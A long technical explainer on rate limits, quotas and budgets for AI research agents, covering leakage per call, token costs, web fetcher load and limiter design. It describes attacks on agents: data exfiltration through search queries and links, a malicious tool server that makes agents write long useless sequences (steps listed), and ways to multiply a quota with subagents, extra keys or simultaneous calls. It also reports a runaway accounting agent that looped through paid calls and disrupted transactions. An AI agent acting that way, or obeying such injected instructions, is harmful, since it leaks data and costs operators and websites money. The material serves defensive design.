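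A privacy budget is a quota on information about a person instead of on calls. Allowing more questions under the same budget makes each answer less accurate. For a question that counts people, the standard method adds noise that averages 1/ε people, where ε is the share of the budget used on that question. If a budget of 1 is split evenly over ten questions, each answer would be off by about ten people on average. Splitting it over 100 questions raises the average error to 100 people. That error would be tolerable in a national census, but it would make the answers useless for a company of 200.

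Like the leakage formula, kε gives an upper limit, and later work has found tighter limits on the total privacy loss from many questions. But differential privacy can't protect most of what the research assistant reads. A search that returns a contract word for word adds no noise, so no finite ε limits what it reveals. The company could use a privacy budget for a tool that reports staff or sales totals, but it has to protect documents by counting records and restricting who can read them.

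### Metering a channel or closing it

The number of calls an attacker needs is the size of the secret in bits divided by the bits each call can carry. The table compares free-text searches with choices among ten links, using illustrative secrets and assuming the attacker sees every call and wastes none.

| Secret | Size in bits | Searches of 120 characters | Choices among ten links |
|---|---|---|---|
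| One customer out of 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| A random 12-character password | 72 | 1 | 22 |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 1 | 78 |
| 1,000 card numbers | 53,151 | 74 | 16,000 |
| 10,000 email addresses | 2,000,000 | 2,778 | about 602,000 |

With free-text searches, a quota of 100 protects only the email addresses. With links, the same quota also protects the card numbers, and lowering it to 20 would protect the password and the key too. Replacing free text with a choice of ten links cuts the capacity of each call by a factor of about 217. No quota could achieve the same reduction for the research assistant's 100 searches, because dividing 100 by 217 gives less than one search.

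Small changes in what each call reveals can therefore make an old quota useless. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found this pattern in attacks on language models, including attempts to extract their hidden instructions. Across seven models, the number of queries an attack needed was roughly inversely proportional to the information leaked per query. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning or its word probabilities added only about half a bit per query, but it cut the typical number of queries needed to get past a model's safety training from thousands to tens. A limit of 500 queries would have stopped many of the attacks that lacked this extra information, but few of those that had it.

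Removing the search tool would close the channel completely, but the research assistant needs to write searches to do its job. OpenAI tries to close the channel only when private information is about to pass through it. Its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check that looks for information from the conversation in an outgoing request, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. In OpenAI's research agent, the check covers both searches and page visits.

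A check like this has to recognise the information, which is hard if the agent has disguised it. Borders and Prakash argue that filters can catch accidental and plain-text leaks but can't identify encrypted data, so they propose limiting the volume. The two controls can support each other. An attacker who splits a key into ten short pieces to get it past a filter uses up ten searches instead of one.

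*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, concludes that rate limits reduce the impact of a compromised agent but can't prevent a high-impact action. It supports this with one citation and no measurements of its own, and fewer than one in twenty of the papers it reviews deal mainly with attacks on what agents do, such as misusing tools. Still, if one search can leak a key, or one fetch can approve a quote, the first call a quota permits can do the harm.

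However, the company running the assistant partly controls how much damage one call can do. It can shorten the search field, let the fetch tool open only addresses from search results, and deliver ten records at a time instead of 1,000. A thief then needs many calls to steal anything large, and the quota starts to protect the company's data as well as its search bill. Passwords and keys are still too short for any workable quota to protect, so the company should keep them out of the documents the assistant can search.

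## What do unlimited reads cost the operator and the sites being read?

A session can be expensive even if it leaks nothing. The company pays the model's provider for every token the model reads, and in a long session the model reads most of them many times. The owners of the websites the assistant visits pay for servers and bandwidth, and they have no control over the company's quota.

### Why the company pays for a page many times

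Each time the research assistant chooses a call, the model rereads its whole context, including every earlier result. A page from the first fetch is still in the context at the fiftieth, and the company pays for the model to read it each time.

Suppose the context starts at S tokens, each result adds r tokens, and the assistant makes n calls before it answers. The model handles n + 1 requests, because it needs one more to write the answer. Ignoring the short text of the calls themselves, it reads this many tokens:

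(n + 1) × S + r × n × (n + 1) / 2

The second part grows with the square of the number of calls. The table assumes a starting context of 5,000 tokens, 2,500 tokens per result (Anthropic's estimate for an average web page) and a price of $3 per million tokens. The starting context and price are illustrative.

| Page fetches | Context at the end | Tokens read in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 192,500 | $0.58 |
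| 50 | 130,000 | 3,442,500 | $10.33 |
| 100 | 255,000 | 13,130,000 | $39.39 |

Ten times as many fetches cost 68 times as much. If the model read everything only once, the longest session would cost about 77 cents.

The order of the calls also affects the cost. A research paper of 125,000 tokens costs about 38 cents if the assistant fetches it last, but $37.50 if it is the first of 100 fetches, because the model then reads it 100 times.

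Operators can reduce these costs. Many model providers discount text repeated from an earlier request. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the session with 100 fetches falls to about $4.60, though it still costs 33 times as much as the session with ten. The agent's program can also delete old pages from the context, at the risk of losing a detail needed later. Subagents also help, because each one keeps fewer old pages in its context. Ten subagents that make ten fetches each would cost $5.78 in total at full price, plus the cost of the parent agent reading their reports.

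The length of a page can matter as much as the number of pages. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens AI search services billed for answering a question about a single page. With the basic version of Anthropic's fetch tool and its optional length limit off, the charge grew with the size of the page, reaching about 760,000 tokens for a 2 MB page. OpenAI's and xAI's charges levelled off on larger pages, in xAI's case because the service read only the first half megabyte.

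A newer version of Anthropic's tool, which lets the model write a program to pick out the relevant parts of a page, used 8 to 22 times as many tokens as the basic version in these tests on 8 KB pages. One question about a 128 KB page, which is smaller than the median homepage in the study, used about 2 million tokens and cost about $4. Filtering should save tokens, but the answers in this test were spread across the whole page, so there was little to discard. The study doesn't show how well the feature works on pages that are mostly irrelevant.

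With a 2 KB page, a question used about as many tokens when the fetch failed as when it worked.

A quota of 100 fetches therefore doesn't usefully limit spending. At $4 a fetch, it would allow $400, ten times the cost of the longest session in the table. To control spending, a company also needs a budget in tokens or money.

### Attacks that run up the bill

Someone who wants to cost the company money can exploit all this without stealing anything. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built an attack for a person who controls one of the agent's tools, for example by offering a malicious copy of a popular tool server. The tool still works and eventually returns the right answer, but the attacker rewrites its descriptions and messages so that getting the answer takes many expensive steps:

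1. The agent calls the tool in the normal way, and the tool's description asks for two extra arguments, a segment number and a long list of numbers called a calibration sequence. The list has no purpose except to make the model write it out.
2. The server accepts the list, reports progress and asks for the next segment, with the full list again.
3. If the model shortens the list, the server reports an error and asks for a complete one.
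4. After a set number of segments, the server returns the genuine result.

The researchers used a search program to improve the wording. It made one small edit at a time, tested the result on a model, and built on the edits that produced longer chains of calls and longer lists.

They tried the attack on six models with 464 questions from two collections of tool-use tasks. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, which wrote an average of 87 tokens per question with the honest tools and 57,255 with the malicious ones, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was about 66 times. These multiples are high partly because the normal cost is tiny. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens written, Mistral Large's average cost per question rises from about a tenth of a cent to 86 cents. The multiples don't include the extra tokens the model reads.

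A user would have little reason to complain, because the agent fell for the attack and still solved the problem in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. Other users of the same hardware would be more likely to notice, because an ordinary job running alongside the attack ran at about half its usual speed.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether checking the content would catch the attacks. They asked the models to judge whether they should abort, and gave full transcripts to two models trained to spot unsafe content. Each check flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. A list of numbers isn't unsafe content, and the tool had requested it.

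The team also tested caps on tokens and tool calls per session. The caps limited the cost, but the attack still worked on most models and adapted to use as much of the allowance as it could. The main tests allowed only about six tool calls, so the research assistant's quota of 100 would not have interrupted them. If a server kept up the same pace for all 100 calls, and the model's context had room, the session would cost about $160 at the illustrative prices above, around four times as much as 100 ordinary fetches. A thousand such sessions would cost about $160,000.

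These results all come from a simulator with prepared tool responses and tasks that needed only one tool. Zhou and colleagues warn that real agents with several tools may behave differently. The company can also avoid this attack by choosing its tool servers carefully, but it can't vet every web page its assistant reads.

Web pages can also raise costs. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, consider an attacker who controls only the material that tools return, such as documents and error messages. The attacker can pad a document with text that stays in the context for the rest of the session, return an enormous result, or send errors that prompt the agent to keep trying. As a defence, the researchers give each part of a task a fixed token budget that retries can't renew.

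*Breaking Agents* (2025), by Boyang Zhang and colleagues, describes an older attack that pushes agents into repeating actions or taking irrelevant ones. According to Zhou and colleagues, this attack often causes the task to fail. The failure makes it easier to notice than an attack that ends with a correct answer.

### A $50,000 loop with no attacker

Agents can also get stuck on their own. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) uses the term "infinite agentic loop" for what happens when an agent keeps calling models and tools because no effective limit covers the repeated steps. Such a limit could be a maximum number of turns, a timeout, a cap on retries or a budget. Popular toolkits for building agents already have some of these limits. LangChain, for example, has a setting for the maximum number of turns, and its makers warn that disabling it may cause an infinite loop.

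Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, describes a company whose accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in less than an hour. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that the loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a company blog post based on the same case, Churchill (2026) writes that a financial firm had assigned the agent to sort out anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem.

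The agent could write to the firm's billing databases as well as read them, and Churchill blames the write access for the disrupted transactions. A read-only agent with access to the same paid services could have run up the same charges, though it could not have changed the accounts.

The agent made more than four calls a second, at an average cost of a little over $3 each. A quota of 100 calls would have stopped it after about 24 seconds and $330. A rate limit of ten calls a minute would have allowed 600 calls in the hour, for about $2,000, and the agent could then have continued for another hour. A quota suits this kind of failure better, because waiting would not have helped the agent succeed.

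Churchill mainly recommends checking the budget before each paid call instead of relying on a spending alert. When spending exceeds $800 a minute, an alert that takes half an hour to reach someone arrives after $25,000 is gone. Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and ask a person for help when it meets an error it can't resolve.

### What a website receives

The operator can see its own bill, but a website's owner can see only the requests the site receives, and it can be hard to tell which ones come from agents. To work around this, Chen, Canini and colleagues set up two websites and recorded all incoming traffic. One was behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, and the other received its visitors directly.

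Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, researchers sent questions to the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to developers. Each question came with the address of a test page. The pages contained codes that a model couldn't guess, so a correct answer proved that the service had read the page. A label in each address showed which service had requested it.

OpenAI and Anthropic sent a median of one request per question, while xAI sent six. The xAI requests overlapped in time, so they were not retries, and they arrived even when the page loaded normally.

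The researchers then made their pages fail in several ways. The table shows how many requests reached the site for each question. For the endless redirect, in which every address sends the visitor to another, it shows how many redirects the service followed.

| What the site returned | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary server error (code 500) | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| A refusal or a missing page (403 or 404) | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
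| An endless redirect | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

OpenAI's pattern is mostly sensible, since a server error may clear up and a missing page probably won't, but eight requests for one question is a lot for a server that is already failing. Anthropic almost never retried. xAI sent several requests whatever happened, and 12 to 28 when the site cut a response off partway.

The team also tested whether the services would wait before retrying a refused request. It returned a 503 code (service temporarily unavailable) and a 429 code, each with a Retry-After header of ten seconds. No service waited ten seconds and then tried again. OpenAI retried the 503 too early and didn't retry the 429. Anthropic gave up both times, and xAI sent its usual overlapping requests.

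A fetcher that gives up after one request puts less load on a site than one that waits and retries, but giving up can hurt the site in another way. When a page returned an error and then recovered, Anthropic's service didn't request it again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and kept describing the page as broken. OpenAI's service sent no new request for about 25 minutes. A site that turns agents away while busy may therefore be missing from answers long after it has recovered.

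The services also download more than they need. A browser that already has a copy of a page can check whether the page has changed and download it again only if it has. None of the three services did this. When xAI read a 2 MB page, it downloaded the whole page several times and used only the first half megabyte.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reuse fetched pages between customers, which spares popular sites many requests. If a thousand people ask OpenAI's service about the same article within half an hour, the site may receive only one fetch. Anthropic and xAI often kept copies for a day or more. But the services mostly ignored sites' instructions about how long to keep a page, so some answers are based on out-of-date copies.

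The one-request median may understate the traffic website owners can expect, because each test question named the page to read. An agent with an open question has to find the relevant pages itself. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Sayyid and colleagues in which one question to ChatGPT or Claude could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. The test sites were also new and small, and the services may treat established sites differently.

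### Why rarely read pages cost more

Large websites keep copies of popular pages on servers close to their readers, and these copies are cheap to send. Requests for pages that few people read usually have to go to a central data centre, so they cost more to serve.

Bots spread their requests across more pages than human readers, who tend to visit the same ones. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots made about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most expensive requests. If each of those requests corresponds to a page view, a bot's visit was about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's. Wikimedia's figures include crawlers that collect text to train models, so they don't show how much of the cost comes from agents answering questions.

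Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which another team sent simulated AI traffic through Varnish, a widely used program for storing copies of web pages. The share of requests that found no stored copy doubled when AI traffic made up a quarter of requests, and tripled when it made up all of them.

The research assistant could easily add to this kind of load. When an employee asks about an obscure battery part, the assistant will open old product sheets and recall notices that other people rarely read. Sharing copies between customers helps little with such pages, because it may be a month before anyone else wants one.

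On Cloudflare's network, fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Publishers get few visitors in return, so many can't cover the extra cost with advertising or subscriptions.

### Thousands of sessions on one site

A per-session quota limits each agent's total requests across all websites, so a single website can still receive any number of requests if enough agents visit it.

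Suppose a regulator recalls a common battery connector, and 5,000 people at hundreds of companies ask their research assistants about it within ten minutes. Each assistant has a quota of 100 fetches and uses four of them on the regulator's website. The site gets 20,000 requests, or about 33 a second. Lowering the quota to ten would not prevent any of them. If each fetch produced six requests, as xAI's did in the tests, the site would get 200 a second.

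The quota does little to protect a small site, even from one company. Forty employees with 100 fetches each can send it 4,000 requests without exceeding their limits.

The regulator can set its own limits on requests to its website, but it has to identify which requests come from the same source. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identify themselves by name. xAI's requests looked like those of ordinary browsers and came from more than a thousand networks. If the regulator's site received 120,000 such requests from 6,000 addresses over ten minutes, each address would average only two a minute. A limit strict enough to stop them would also block people reading the recall notices.

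A site can also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Of the three services, only Anthropic's fetcher requested the file. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person's question triggers the fetch. That is reasonable for one reader and one page, but it leaves a small site with no way to refuse thousands of such fetches at once.

Chen and colleagues see some promise in proposals for fetchers to sign their requests cryptographically, so that a site could recognise an agent from any address and set a limit for it. They also suggest labelling each fetch as essential to an answer or only exploratory, so that an overloaded site could slow down the exploratory ones first. Both ideas depend on the companies that run the fetchers, and a company that disguises its requests as browser traffic has little reason to label them honestly.

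Those companies could do more than anyone else to protect websites, because requests from thousands of sessions pass through their systems. They could cap the total number of requests they send to each site and pause when a site asks them to. The company in the example can do the same on a smaller scale if its gateway counts fetches per website across all employees' sessions. If one employee's assistant has just fetched a public recall notice, the gateway can also give the stored copy to the next employee who needs it.

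## How does a limiter count calls, and whose calls does it add together?

To enforce a limit of ten searches a minute, a gateway needs a rule for when each minute starts and a rule for which agents' searches go into the same total. Developers choose different rules, so one gateway can let through three times as many searches in a minute as another with the same advertised limit. An agent that starts ten subagents can get ten more allowances if each subagent has its own count.

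### Four ways to count

The simplest method is a fixed window. If the limit is ten web searches a minute, for example, the gateway keeps a count of searches for the current clock minute. When a search arrives in a new minute, the gateway first resets the count to zero. If the count is below ten, it adds one and allows the search. Otherwise it refuses the search. Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting*, which covers a tool server for searching a company's machine records, describes fixed windows that start at 9:00, 9:01 and so on.

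Any fixed-window limiter can allow twice its limit in a short time, by allowing the full limit just before one window ends and again just after the next begins. For example, the research assistant can make ten searches at 9:00:59 and ten more at 9:01:00, which is 20 in about a second.

Longer windows allow bigger bursts. The code-hosting service GitHub allows each logged-in user 5,000 requests an hour, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*, and its responses include the time when the current window resets. A program could send 5,000 requests just before the reset and 5,000 just after. GitHub slows such bursts with a second limit of 900 points a minute on any one endpoint, an address that handles one kind of request. Most reads count as one point, so 10,000 reads of a single endpoint would take about 11 minutes.

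A sliding window has no boundary to exploit. The gateway stores a timestamp for every search it allows. When a new search arrives, the gateway deletes timestamps more than a minute old, and if fewer than ten remain, it allows the search and stores the new timestamp. No 60-second period can then contain more than ten allowed searches. The drawback is that this takes more memory. For a limit like GitHub's, the gateway might have to store 5,000 timestamps for each user, or about 40 kB at eight bytes each, instead of one small number.

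A version that uses less memory keeps only two counts, one for the current minute and one for the minute before, and assumes that the earlier searches were evenly spread. If the assistant made ten searches in the previous minute, then at 9:01:15 the limiter still counts three-quarters of them, or 7.5, which leaves room for two more. The assumption can be wrong. If all ten came at 9:00:59, the assistant can make nine more by 9:01:58, provided it spreads them out, for a total of 19 in 59 seconds.

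The names of these methods aren't always reliable. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and a company's applications, and its reference version allows 240 requests in 60 seconds. The paper calls this rule a fixed window, but its formula counts the requests accepted in the 60 seconds before each new one, which makes it a sliding window. A developer who built a fixed window instead could let through 480 requests within 60 seconds around the boundary between two windows, twice as many as the formula allows.

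A token bucket allows short bursts on purpose. The gateway keeps a balance of tokens, each good for one call, and tops it up at a steady rate. (These tokens have nothing to do with the chunks of text that models read, so "credits" is a clearer word for them.) With a capacity of b credits and a refill rate of r, the gateway handles each search like this:

1. It adds r × (time since the last update) to the balance, up to a maximum of b.
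2. If the balance is at least one, it subtracts one and allows the search.
3. If the balance is below one, it refuses the search and subtracts nothing.

A token bucket with a capacity of 20 and a refill rate of ten a minute lets an assistant that has been idle for two minutes make 20 searches at once, then one every six seconds. This suits agents, which often send several searches together and then spend a while reading. According to *Rate limits*, Anthropic uses token buckets to limit access to its models, but may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second. A customer who knows only the published rate therefore can't tell how large a burst will get through.

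The generic cell rate algorithm makes the same decisions from a single stored number. Engineers developed it for ATM, a 1990s network technology that carried data in small units of equal size called cells. The gateway stores the time D at which the next call would be due if calls came at an even spacing of G. It also has a tolerance, τ, for how early a call may come. For a call at time t:

- If t is earlier than D − τ, the gateway refuses the call and leaves D unchanged.
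- Otherwise, it allows the call and sets D to max(D, t) + G.

Setting G to six seconds and τ to (b − 1) × G, or 114 seconds, matches the token bucket above. If an idle assistant makes 20 searches at exactly noon, D moves to 12:02:00. The gateway will allow a 21st search 114 seconds before D, at 12:00:06. Subtracting the current time from that gives the waiting time for a Retry-After header.

The table compares the four methods for a limit of ten searches a minute. The last two have a capacity of 20.

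| Method | What the gateway stores | Most searches in a minute | In an hour | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | A count and the current minute | 20 | 610 | 14,410 |
| Sliding window | Up to ten times | 10 | 600 | 14,400 |
| Token bucket | A balance and a time | 30 | 620 | 14,420 |
| Generic cell rate algorithm | One time | 30 | 620 | 14,420 |

The choice of method matters for a server that can't handle 20 searches at once. Over a day it makes almost no difference.

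### Why a rate limit needs a quota beside it

The totals for the token bucket follow from a short argument. At the start of any period, the bucket holds at most b credits. Over a period of length T, the gateway adds at most rT more. Each search uses one credit, so the number of searches is at most:

b + rT

With b = 20 and r = 10 a minute, the limiter allows up to 20 + 600 = 620 searches in an hour and 20 + 14,400 = 14,420 in a day. Leaking the earlier list of 10,000 customer email addresses takes 2,778 searches, so an agent could do it in a little over four and a half hours without exceeding its rate limit.

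Lowering the refill rate doesn't solve this. To hold the assistant to 100 searches a day with the same burst of 20, the company would have to cut it to one search every 18 minutes. An employee who used up the first 20 searches in the morning would then find the assistant almost useless.

A quota is a token bucket that is never refilled (r = 0), so the formula gives b searches however long the session lasts. If the company combines its quota of 100 with the rate limit above, the assistant needs at least eight minutes to use up the quota. A quota alone would let an agent stuck in a loop make all 100 searches within seconds.

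Companies that sell access to models also combine a per-minute limit with a monthly cap. Anthropic's lowest published rate limit for its Claude Fable 5.2 model is 500,000 input tokens a minute, and its lowest standard tier has a spending cap of $500 a month. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, a program reading at the full rate would reach the monthly cap in about five and a half hours. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* lists caps on tokens per minute and per month, and customers can set a monthly spending limit for each workspace, a division of their account.

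Anthropic also has a ramp limit, which restricts how fast a customer's use of a model can grow. Each minute, the customer can exceed its recent peak by one fixed step, and the limit comes back down after a quiet period. A thief who suddenly uses a stolen key to send far more traffic than its owner ever did could therefore have requests refused while still under the published rate. The same can happen to an honest customer starting a large job, so Anthropic advises starting such jobs slowly.

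### What to count

Operators usually count calls because it is easy, but the number of calls is a poor measure of most harms an agent can do. They can also track how much data the calls carry or how much they cost.

| What the gateway counts | Harm it tracks | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Loops, and load on a tool's servers | One call leaks a key |
| Bytes sent | Data leaving in searches and addresses | A leak of a few bytes |
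| Records returned | Bulk collection | The agent reads one very sensitive record |
| Distinct destinations | Data going to many outsiders | All the data goes to one site |
| Model tokens | The model bill | A paid tool runs up charges |
| Money | The whole bill | A free call leaks data |

The number of records retrieved can be far larger than the number of calls. GitHub's service for storing large files, for example, allows users who haven't logged in 300 requests a minute, but each request covers 100 files by default, so they can download 30,000 files a minute.

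To limit destinations, an operator may need to count both the fetches from each site and the number of different sites a session contacts. In the attack on Claude's chat service that spelled out private details through links, every link led to the same site. A low limit on fetches per site would have cut the attack short, but a limit on the number of sites would not have stopped it. An attacker could get around the per-site limit by using several sites, so the operator might also limit the number of sites. That limit has to be fairly loose, because broad research needs many sites.

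Some services count a call more heavily if it uses more resources. Most GitHub requests that change something count as five points, compared with one for a read. GitHub also limits a program to 90 seconds of processor time per minute, which is possible because several processors can work on its requests at once. Honeycomb, whose service monitors running software, allows agents 50 calls a minute with most of its tools, fewer with tools that use more resources, and more with those that only list what is available.

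Even a count of tokens depends on what the provider includes. For most customers, Anthropic's rate limits don't count input that its servers have cached from an earlier request. In the earlier example of a session with 100 page fetches, the model reads 13.13 million tokens, but only 255,000 of them are new. The session uses about half a minute's worth of the 500,000-token-per-minute limit if the cache works perfectly, and 26 minutes' worth with no caching. The limit tracks the work Anthropic's computers have to do, and the customer still pays a reduced price for the cached tokens.

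Whoever sets a limit must also decide which requests count as calls. In *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit*, a post on the blog of the gateway company Zuplo, nate (2026) reports that one of Amazon's tool servers accepted only about one request every 15 seconds from each internet address. The Model Context Protocol then required a client to send one request to introduce itself and another to list the tools before it could call one. The second request exceeded the limit, so clients gave up before calling any tool. The fault lasted until April 2026. Zhu and colleagues recommend a separate allowance for requests that list tools, which would prevent this.

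It also matters whether the limiter counts refused calls. Zhu and colleagues check the rate limit before checking whether the agent may use a tool, while Microsoft's draft puts the budget check last. The earlier check can slow down a hijacked agent that tries one forbidden tool after another, as long as the gateway counts those attempts. An employee's quota on successful searches, however, should probably not count calls that the gateway refused.

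### Whose calls go into one total

A gateway stores each count under a key and adds together calls that have the same key. In Cloudflare's rate-limiting tool for developers, the key can be any text. A common choice combines a user's identifier with the part of the service the user is calling. For the research assistant, the key could be a session number plus "web search", which limits the searches in each session, or an employee number plus "web search", which limits an employee's searches across all their sessions.

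If the key contains the session number, an employee who splits a task across k sessions gets k times the quota. Leaking the 10,000 email addresses takes 28 sessions, and a short program can start 28 sessions as easily as one. An honest employee might also open a second session because the first ran out of searches.

Subagents can multiply the quota without anybody opening a new session by hand. If the assistant starts ten subagents and each of those starts ten more, there are 111 agents. With a quota of 100 searches each, they can make 11,100 searches to answer one question.

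The operator can prevent this by labelling every subagent's calls with the original session, so that they all draw on one allowance of 100. The first few subagents may use up the allowance before the others start. Alternatively, the parent can divide its allowance and give each subagent ten searches. No subagent can take more than its share, but one may run out while another has searches left, so the program should return unused searches to the parent. In either case, the operator's software, not the model, has to apply the labels.

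Many services count calls by user instead, so opening extra sessions doesn't get around the limit. Honeycomb gives each person who logs in one allowance for all their sessions, but everything sent with the same API key, a long password for software, shares one allowance. Two colleagues with separate logins can therefore each make 50 calls a minute with a typical tool, but if they share a key, they get 50 between them.

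If a limiter counts calls by key, a user may be able to get around it by creating more keys. Sentry, which collects error reports from software, explains in *Rate Limits* that it counts by the caller's identity, so creating more keys doesn't allow more calls.

The OpenPort design is weaker here because Zhu and colleagues require a separate count for each combination of key and internet address. They want to limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but a thief who used the key from ten addresses would get ten counts and could send 2,400 requests a minute instead of 240. An honest company would also get extra counts while replacing a key, because the old and new keys both work for a time. They recommend but do not require an additional count for each connected application, which would close both gaps.

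Someone with many accounts can get around a per-user limit. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a study of controls on deployed AI models, lists this among the threats from users as "distributed Sybil queries". Ansari considers 12 combinations of attacker type and skill and finds rate limits relevant to six. They are adequate against two of these and only partly effective against the other four.

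Since each level leaves a gap, operators nest their limits. The company might, for example, allow 100 searches per session, 300 per employee per day and 2,000 per day for everyone together. A search goes ahead only if all three counts have room. One employee's account would need ten days to leak the email addresses, however many sessions it opened. Ten accounts working together could make 3,000 searches a day under their own limits, but the company-wide limit would make the theft take two days.

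The gateway has to check every level before it adds to any of the counts. If it counted a search against the session first and then refused it because of the company-wide limit, the employee would lose part of the session's quota for a search that never ran.

Anthropic's limits apply at two main levels, the organisation and the workspace. The customer can set limits for its workspaces that are lower than the organisation's. In Anthropic's example, an organisation limited to 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000. The other workspaces can then always use at least 10,000, plus whatever the capped workspace leaves over. The workspaces' limits may add up to more than 40,000, but the organisation's limit still applies. A sample in Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* lists a workspace's limit of 1,000 requests a minute alongside its organisation's limit of 4,000.

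### When honest agents share an allowance

A limit that adds together calls from more sources is harder to evade, but it lets honest agents use up each other's allowances. GitHub counts all requests that programs make on a user's behalf towards that user's limit of 5,000 an hour, so a coding agent, a backup program and the user's own scripts all share one allowance.

GitHub gives some business customers' applications a higher limit of 15,000 requests, but the requests they make for a user also count against the 5,000 limit on that user's own scripts. If such an application makes 10,000 requests for a user, it can still make 5,000 more, while the user's scripts can't make any.

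Agents that don't log in can face a much lower shared limit. GitHub allows only 60 anonymous requests an hour from each internet address. If all forty employees' sessions with the research assistant used GitHub's programming interface without logging in, through the company's one address, they would average one and a half requests an hour each. If the sessions shared a key on a server with OpenPort's limit of 240 requests a minute, they would average six a minute each, but one agent stuck in a loop could use nearly all 240.

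In May 2026, nate reported that Sentry's tool server for agents allowed each user 60 requests a minute, and that a user running three or four automated jobs in parallel had exhausted this within seconds. Four jobs sharing that limit average one request every four seconds each. According to the tool server's instructions, reproduced in Glama's *Sentry MCP*, the server now has the same limits as Sentry's ordinary programming interface. Those limits differ by endpoint, so Sentry's general documentation gives no single figure. The instructions say that agents most often hit the per-second limits by running many calls in parallel, and recommend running calls one at a time.

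A service can also count agents' calls separately from other calls. Buildkite runs automated builds and tests for software teams, and its *Remote MCP server rate limits* describes a limit of 50 requests a minute for each user's agents, separate from the limit for the customer's other software. Buildkite introduced the separate limit so that one person couldn't exhaust the whole organisation's allowance. An agent stuck in a loop then slows down only its own user. But limits per user don't cap the total, since a hundred users could together make 5,000 requests a minute.

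The company could copy a compromise from network engineering, which is to guarantee each user a minimum rate and let users borrow whatever is left. With 240 requests a minute for forty employees, the company's gateway could guarantee each employee three a minute and keep the other 120 for anyone who needs them. An employee working alone could borrow all 120, and a colleague who logged in later would still get three a minute straight away.

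### Calls that arrive together

Models can make several tool calls in one turn, and subagents often work at the same time, so a gateway has to handle calls that arrive together. If it reads the count, checks it and writes the new count in separate steps, extra calls can get through. Suppose the count is 99 when ten searches arrive at once. The gateway can read 99 for each of them, let all ten through and write 100 each time. The count is then 100, although the assistant has made 109 searches.

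If this happens with every batch of ten searches, each batch raises the count by only one, so the assistant could make 1,000 searches on a quota of 100.

For a simple count of calls, the gateway can fix this by checking and raising the count in one step that no other call can interrupt. That isn't enough for a limit on records, tokens or money, because the gateway learns the true amount only after the call. It can reserve an amount first and settle afterwards:

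1. The gateway works out the most that the call could cost.
2. In one uninterrupted step, it checks whether that amount fits in what is left of the budget, and reserves it if so. Otherwise, it refuses the call.
3. It sends the call.
4. When the result arrives, it charges the true cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

Suppose a session has $6 left and the assistant requests two pages at once, each of which could cost up to $4. If the gateway checked the balance without reserving anything, both fetches would go ahead and the session could spend $8. With reservations, the first fetch sets aside $4 and the second has to wait, because only $2 is left. If the first costs 40 cents, the gateway releases the other $3.60 and the second fetch can go ahead.

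Reserving too much for each call can block others that would have fit within the budget, while reserving too little lets the total go over the limit. Anthropic estimates a request's input tokens at the start and corrects the figure while the request runs. It reserves nothing for output and counts those tokens only as the model writes them, so customers don't lose any of their rate limit by allowing long answers. However, several requests can start while there seems to be plenty of room, then all produce long answers and push the total over the limit.

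The operator can make estimates more accurate by capping what each call can return. If a document search can return 1,000 records, the gateway has to reserve 1,000 or risk going over the limit, but with a cap of ten it only has to reserve ten.

When a call fails to return a result, as when a page fetch times out, the provider may still charge for it, so the gateway should count the whole reservation as spent until the actual cost is known. The gateway also needs a deadline for settling reservations, because a program that crashes during a call could otherwise hold part of the budget permanently.

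### Several gateways, and a counter that fails

Large companies often run several copies of a gateway or tool server and divide the traffic among them. Splunk's tool server keeps a separate count on each machine and doesn't combine them. If an administrator sets a limit of 100 calls a minute and four machines share the traffic, agents can make up to 400 calls a minute. Because Splunk uses fixed windows, they could make 800 calls in a few seconds, 400 just before one window ends and 400 just after the next begins. Splunk's server has no limits until an administrator sets them.

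The administrator could set the limit on each machine to 25, but uneven traffic would then cause refusals on one machine while another sat idle. A shared counter gives an exact total, but every call then needs an extra request to the counter, and the counter can fail.

When the shared counter is unavailable, the gateway must either refuse calls or let them through uncounted. Microsoft's draft requires a gateway that breaks down to refuse calls. This is the right default for searches of private documents and for paid tools, where uncounted calls could expose data or run up a bill. It would be excessive for a rate limit that only smooths traffic to the company's own staff handbook, because a small fault would stop everyone's work. In that case, the gateway could use a rough limit of its own until the shared counter returned.

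A gateway can also reserve calls from the shared counter in small batches. It might reserve ten of a session's 100 searches at a time, and the counter would mark them as used immediately. If the counter then failed, the gateway could allow whatever was left of those ten and refuse any more. The session could never exceed its quota, and a short failure might go unnoticed. If the gateway crashed, the session would lose at most ten searches.

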